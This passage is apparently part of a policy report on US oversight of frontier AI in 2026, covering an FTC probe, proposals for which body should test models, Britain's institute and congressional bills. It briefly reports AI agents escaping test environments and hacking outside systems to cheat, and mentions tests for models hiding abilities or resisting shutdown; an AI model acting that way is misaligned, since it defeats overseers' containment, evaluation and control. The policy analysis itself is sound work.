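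Ferguson helps lead the task force while his commission, the FTC, investigates two of the companies the task force deals with. The FTC is looking into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, over AI agents that escaped their testing environments, Stan reported on 4 October. Formal demands for information were then expected within weeks. Ferguson had also been present when the companies signed the Accord.

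His two roles affect incident reporting. A company whose agent escapes a test is supposed to tell the task force, which he helps lead while also running an investigation into escaped agents. The company's lawyers will therefore treat every report as possible evidence and may advise the company to say little.

Aviation regulators faced the same difficulty and separated collecting reports from enforcing rules. American pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally agrees not to use the reports to punish them, except for accidents and crimes. The task force could copy this by having a body without enforcement powers receive the reports. CAISI would fit that description better than the Pentagon or the FTC.

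Ferguson could also be useful on the task force. His agency, the FTC, can compel companies to hand over documents, so he can learn whether their public accounts of an incident are complete. Federal law restricts how the FTC shares those documents, but his general experience could still help the task force decide what companies should report.

He could also give the Accord some of the legal force it lacks. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has often done so when firms broke public promises about privacy. It might have a case if a developer falsely told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls. A case based on a promise to "aim to" hold a meeting would be much harder to build.

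The opposite worry is that Ferguson will go easy on companies that cooperate with the White House, or use the investigation to press those that do not. Trump dismissed the commission's two Democratic members in March 2025, so no Democrat is there to object. No published evidence shows that either the investigation or the task force's talks have influenced the other. But a company that receives a request from the task force knows that Ferguson is one of the people making it, which makes the request harder to call voluntary.

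The overlap could also cause trouble for the FTC. In 1970 the D.C. Circuit threw out a commission decision because the chairman had given a speech suggesting he had already made up his mind about the case. If the FTC brought an administrative case against OpenAI or Anthropic, the company could argue that Ferguson had prejudged the case, citing, for example, his October warning to AI developers about "a failure to take responsibility". Ferguson could avoid that argument by leaving one of the two matters to someone else.

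The investigation of METR affects the Accord's timetable. Few organisations have much experience evaluating frontier models, and METR is an obvious candidate for the outside evaluations that six companies have promised to arrange by 31 December. A company might now hesitate to hire an evaluator under federal investigation, especially when the official in charge of it also helps oversee the Accord.

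## Who should lead the assessment of model risks?

By autumn 2026 there were proposals to give the testing of frontier models to the NSA, the Commerce Department, or a new body funded largely by industry. The Trump administration mostly preferred to leave testing to the companies. The best choice depends on which dangers matter most and whose conflicts of interest are easiest to control. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US committee that reviews foreign investment offer some evidence of how these designs might work.

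### The case for security agencies

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, wants mandatory government reviews of AI models. He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His argument is strongest for hacking, because an NSA tester can check whether a model can carry out the methods foreign spies are using now, while a private tester may never learn of them.

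On 10 November, Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act. The bill would require developers to give the NSA a covered model before its first release and again after substantial changes, along with information about its training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to review it, with a possible 30-day extension. It would look for abilities that help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, so its review would be broader than the one under the June order. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

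The NSA specialises in communications and computers, so it would need other agencies' scientists to judge a model's answers about pathogens. Its deputy director also said in August that the agency wanted access to all of the models. The NSA may be slow to recommend weakening a model's hacking skills if it hopes to use them.

Mingyan Liu of the Federation of American Scientists would leave the final decision with the security agencies but add an outside check. The Pentagon would appoint federally funded research and development centres to assess the testing standards. These are non-profit organisations that work mainly for a government sponsor, and Liu's examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money.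 Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP, a programme in which outside assessors examine cloud services and federal agencies decide whether to authorise them.

Liu accepts that another assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already have Pentagon contracts. A harder problem is that the centres are less independent of the security agencies than of the developers. The NSA sponsors one centre Liu names, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, which would therefore be checking its own funder's work.

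Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, after consulting the NSA and CISA. The criteria would depend on what an organisation does, so a regional hospital network could work out whether it qualified for early access to a model.

### The case for Commerce

Those who want Commerce to lead see testing as a measurement problem, which is NIST's speciality. In a statement included in *Future of AI Innovation* (2026), from the Office of Senator Todd Young, the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, called NIST "uniquely positioned" to develop AI benchmarks. NIST does not punish companies, so an engineer can show it a failed test with less fear of the consequences. The June restriction on Anthropic weakened that advantage, because another part of Commerce had the power to act on a bad result.

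The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, more than eight times its current appropriation. It also asks the White House to give each agency a clear role, and wants CAISI to be allowed to advise senior officials and AI companies directly. Advising them directly might have given CAISI more influence over the June restriction.

OpenAI also favours CAISI. Its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out a plan to address hacking, biological misuse, autonomy and alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend). According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the main element of the plan is a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. The institute therefore argues that the requirement would be effective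 only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every release.

### The case for a supervised self-regulator

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private organisation, funded by brokerage firms, that writes rules for them and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. Under Hassabis's plan, companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later be required for releasing a model in the United States.

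Three days later, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026). Vinh Nguyen is a former NSA official, and Elham Tabassi is NIST's former chief AI adviser.

Industry funding could pay for the salaries and computing that Congress has not funded, but companies would then be paying the people who assess them. Nguyen and colleagues compare this to credit-rating agencies, which took money from the issuers of the securities they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA, the industry-funded body that regulates US brokers, has more public members than industry members on its board, but Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because public members can develop conflicts of interest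 too.

They would instead split the work among separate organisations. Funders outside the industry would pay the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. For example, RAND, which does classified research, could work with the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil rights. Companies would have to promise money and access together for several years, including access to models they use only internally.

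In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (October 2026), Nguyen described a design closer to what the industry might choose. He predicted that the Super Intelligence Force would implicitly let the six Accord companies set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety specifications and standards for responding to incidents.

Nguyen warned that nobody would trust the six companies to define safety alone. He proposed a second class of members from finance, health care, government laboratories and public-interest groups. These members could object publicly or appeal to an overseer chosen by the task force if the companies rejected their advice. A national laboratory such as Sandia, or a federally funded research centre, would help decide what to measure for national security. Allies such as Britain would also have a forum to comment.

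These members would only advise, so a lot would depend on whether the overseer could overrule the companies. One of FINRA's main strengths is that federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, but a developer that disliked its test results could leave a voluntary AI body. Competitors that agreed to delay their models might also need protection from antitrust law.

Others want the assessor to be independent of both government and industry. *AI Governance* (2026), a paper on the Technology Policy Institute's website, proposes a research institution with a permanent endowment that funders cannot take back. The paper argues that bodies inside government are politically fragile, and says that the government dismantled and repurposed the US AI Safety Institute in less than two years. Much of the institute's work continued at CAISI, so the paper overstates the change, but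 the events of 2026 support its general point about political fragility. An endowed institution would still need a law or a company's consent to see an unreleased model.

### The case for leaving tests to companies

Trump argues that strict oversight could weaken the United States in its competition with China, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Bessent puts more weight on responsibility, saying AI laboratories must answer for their own products. When technology leaders worried that models might escape control, he replied that they should slow down in that case, according to the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới's *Mỹ lập “Lực lượng Siêu trí tuệ”*.

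There is a good practical argument for having developers lead the assessment. They employ many of the best specialists and can fix a fault immediately. They can also test a model throughout its training, while an agency may see it for only a few weeks.

Private testing has worked in other industries. *AI and Global Security* (2026), a Hoover Institution working paper, describes how Underwriters Laboratories began certifying product safety in the 1890s. Its certificates became a practical requirement once building codes, insurers and retailers relied on its standards. But this success depended partly on government, because building codes are public rules, and AI has no equivalent code yet.

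Connor Martin's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* (Council on Foreign Relations) argues that pledges like the Accord will not slow anyone down while companies gain more from racing ahead than they lose from safety failures. Recent accidents also weaken the case for company testing. In September, Nguyen's *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) cited reports of AI agents that had broken out of their test environments and hacked outside systems to cheat. Government testers could also fail to contain an agent, but a second tester could at least check a company's containment before the next test.

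### Hacking or a wider set of dangers

If the main danger is cyberattack, the NSA is the strongest candidate. Its case is weaker if biological misuse and loss of control matter as much. To test for loss of control, evaluators might check whether a model hides its abilities or keeps working after someone tries to shut it down. The NSA's experience with foreign hackers would help little with such tests.

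Official opinion seems to be moving towards the wider set of risks. The June order covers only hacking, but the risk report the Super Intelligence Force commissioned in October goes further, as RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) notes. Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell's framework covers biological threats, loss of control and agents that escape secure testing environments, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. She wants NIST to write the standards, with continuous testing by government and independent experts.

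No single agency has all this expertise, so the lead agency needs to be good at borrowing specialists from others. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a civilian department and works with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists, which is some evidence that a testing body can use security expertise without belonging to a security agency.

### What the British institute publishes

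The British institute, founded in November 2023, is the closest foreign counterpart to CAISI. The Associated Press says in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) that CAISI gets about one-eighth as much money as the British institute. That implies a British budget of about $80 million a year, close to the £66 million the institute has given on its website.

The British institute also publishes more about American models. In late 2024, it and CAISI's predecessor published results from joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The British institute's first trends report, in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models but did not give results for each one. The institute also gives away its testing software, Inspect.

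The British institute has no power to regulate. The British government said at the start that the institute was "not a regulator", and no law makes developers submit their models. In April 2024, Politico reported that several leading companies had not yet given the institute access to models before release. By 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were using their safety documents to list flaws the institute had found. Money, skilled staff and published work seem to have helped it gain influence, but a company could still withdraw its cooperation.

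British testers could report that Mythos was a step up from earlier models without publishing instructions for an attack. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that an American body similarly publish its ratings, share its findings confidentially with the developer and classify the details of dangerous abilities. They want to settle these categories before the first classified finding, because secrecy tends to spread when nobody has defined its limits.

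The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety testing, in which government researchers crash cars and publish the results. Unlike a crash-test score, a detailed report on a model's hacking skills could help an attacker. But a rating of how well the model's safeguards work would usually reveal much less.

### Judging an industry while promoting it

The Commerce Department helps American companies sell abroad, so it may be reluctant to publish bad results about their models. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted nuclear reactors and regulated their safety. In 1974, Congress passed a law that moved safety regulation to a new agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

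Britain's experience is more encouraging for Commerce. Its AI Security Institute belongs to a department that also promotes the technology industry, yet it has published unflattering findings about the safeguards of leading models. That suggests a tester can do honest work inside such a department, but the institute is not independent of ministers. In February 2025 they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech.

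Moving the work to the NSA would replace one conflict of interest with another, because the NSA uses the models. A separate agency with its own budget and fixed terms for its leaders would have the fewest conflicts, but it would take years to build. In the meantime, Congress could require CAISI to publish a summary of each test after the model's release and explain anything it left out.

### Hiring and keeping testers

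Nguyen and colleagues say that people who can test frontier models are the scarcest resource. Their proposals include scholarships in return for public service, and conflict-of-interest rules that would make evaluation a career rather than a step towards a job at an AI company.

Security agencies can offer interesting classified work, but clearances take months and are closed to most foreign nationals, who make up a large share of AI researchers. A federally funded centre or an industry-funded body could pay more than the civil service. Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000, a high salary for British government work, and recruited its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, from Google DeepMind.

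More funding would also help CAISI, but it would not have kept Collin Burns in his job. The White House reportedly removed him over his past work at Anthropic. If experience at a leading developer disqualifies candidates, any government testing body will struggle to hire the people who know the models best.

### How the foreign-investment committee settles disagreements

Security and economic departments already decide together on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for threats to national security. The treasury secretary chairs it, and its nine voting members include the Pentagon, Homeland Security, Commerce and State. The director of national intelligence analyses the threat but has no vote.

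Suppose a foreign company wants to buy an American maker of hospital software. The Treasury chooses another department, perhaps Homeland Security, to lead the case with it. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States has 45 days for a first review, and any voting member who sees an unresolved threat can force an investigation of up to 45 more days. Members seek consensus, and if their staff cannot agree, the dispute goes to senior officials and then to the secretaries. They may agree on conditions, such as keeping patients' data in the United States. If they still disagree, the committee sends the president a report with the differing views, and he has 15 days to decide.

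The procedure forced a decision but did not keep politics out when Japan's Nippon Steel tried to buy US Steel. The committee told President Biden in December 2024 that it could not agree, and he blocked the deal on 3 January 2025. Trump ordered another review and allowed the purchase in June 2025 with security conditions.

A similar committee for AI would give the departments a way to settle disagreements, which the June order does not publicly provide. In June, it could have required Commerce to present its evidence against Anthropic to other departments. But CFIUS's first review alone takes longer than the government's maximum access period under the June order, and the government cannot wait that long to act on an AI model that is already helping attackers. An AI committee would need an emergency procedure, perhaps a short restriction that expires unless the members renew it.

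Companies also have some protection in CFIUS cases. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had a right to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond, even though courts cannot review the president's final decision. An AI developer could get the same right without seeing the NSA's secret tests.

### The bills before Congress

Only Congress can give CAISI a permanent legal basis or make testing compulsory by statute. The table compares the main federal proposals.

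| Proposal | Who would assess models | Effect on releases | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363 | CAISI, under a slightly different name | None; standards are voluntary | Through the House Science Committee |
| FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Private auditors and licensed verifiers | Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee |
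| American AI Security Act | NSA, under rules written by Commerce | Release would generally depend on following NSA recommendations | In two House committees |
| SAFE AI Act | A process led by NIST | Not specified in published summaries | Part of Senator Mark Warner's July framework |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A new federal agency | A ban on superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until the agency exists | Introduced in both chambers |

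The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) is the bill that would most directly secure CAISI's future. The committee approved it unanimously in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year. It would also give CAISI only a temporary legal basis, because the section authorising the centre would end five years after the bill became law, according to a summary by PRIA, a website that analyses bills.

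Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it until the bill was closer to a floor vote. He also withdrew an amendment that would have removed a limit on how many critical technical experts the centre could hire. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has told lawmakers that CAISI would benefit from more resources, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

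In February, Republican Senator Todd Young and Senator Cantwell reintroduced a similar bill that would also create testing facilities with the national laboratories, according to *Young, Cantwell Reintroduce Future of AI Innovation Act* (Office of Senator Todd Young, 2026).

A statute would make CAISI harder to abolish but would not necessarily make it independent. Under a broader House draft from June, the commerce secretary would have appointed CAISI's director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). To protect directors from a removal like Burns's, Congress would have to add a fixed term or limits on dismissal, and the courts might not uphold those limits.

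The FRONTIER Act, from Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on private assessors. In the June draft, CAISI would have certified them, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The bill instead has a new under secretary for AI security at Commerce license them, according to *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, from the pseudonymous newsletter amuse. Large developers would publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and have auditors check each year that they follow it. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the plan is good enough.

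Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this approach, argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than Congress can rewrite a law, and that the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails. Fathom also wants officials to have powers they can use before a catastrophe is imminent. The main concern raised in the newsletter is that a shortage of verifiers could delay new products as effectively as a ban. The bill requires the Government Accountability Office to check for a shortage every year, but its reports would not create more verifiers.

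All the bills lapse when the new Congress takes office in January 2027, unless Congress passes them first. That looked difficult, since none of the eleven AI bills the House Science Committee approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte hoped to combine them with the FRONTIER Act for a December vote.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will then hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. They will need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and about 30 House Republicans to override a Trump veto. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan laws but calls their scope and timing uncertain.

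The likely Senate committee leaders favour NIST. Cantwell is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, and Warner may chair the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the NSA. Warner favours NIST even though his committee would gain influence if the NSA led instead.

The FRONTIER Act may lose some Republican support. According to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite, Trahan has revised it to leave stricter state laws in force and to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, but Obernolte has not agreed to the changes. The White House may also object. In February it called a Utah bill on frontier models "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), and the bill then died in the state senate.

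House Democrats also disagree about which committee should handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the expected speaker, has not ruled out a special panel, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work from them. A bill like H.R. 9363, which would give CAISI a legal basis for five years, could avoid much of that dispute because it leaves companies' duties unchanged and the House Science Committee approved it without opposition.
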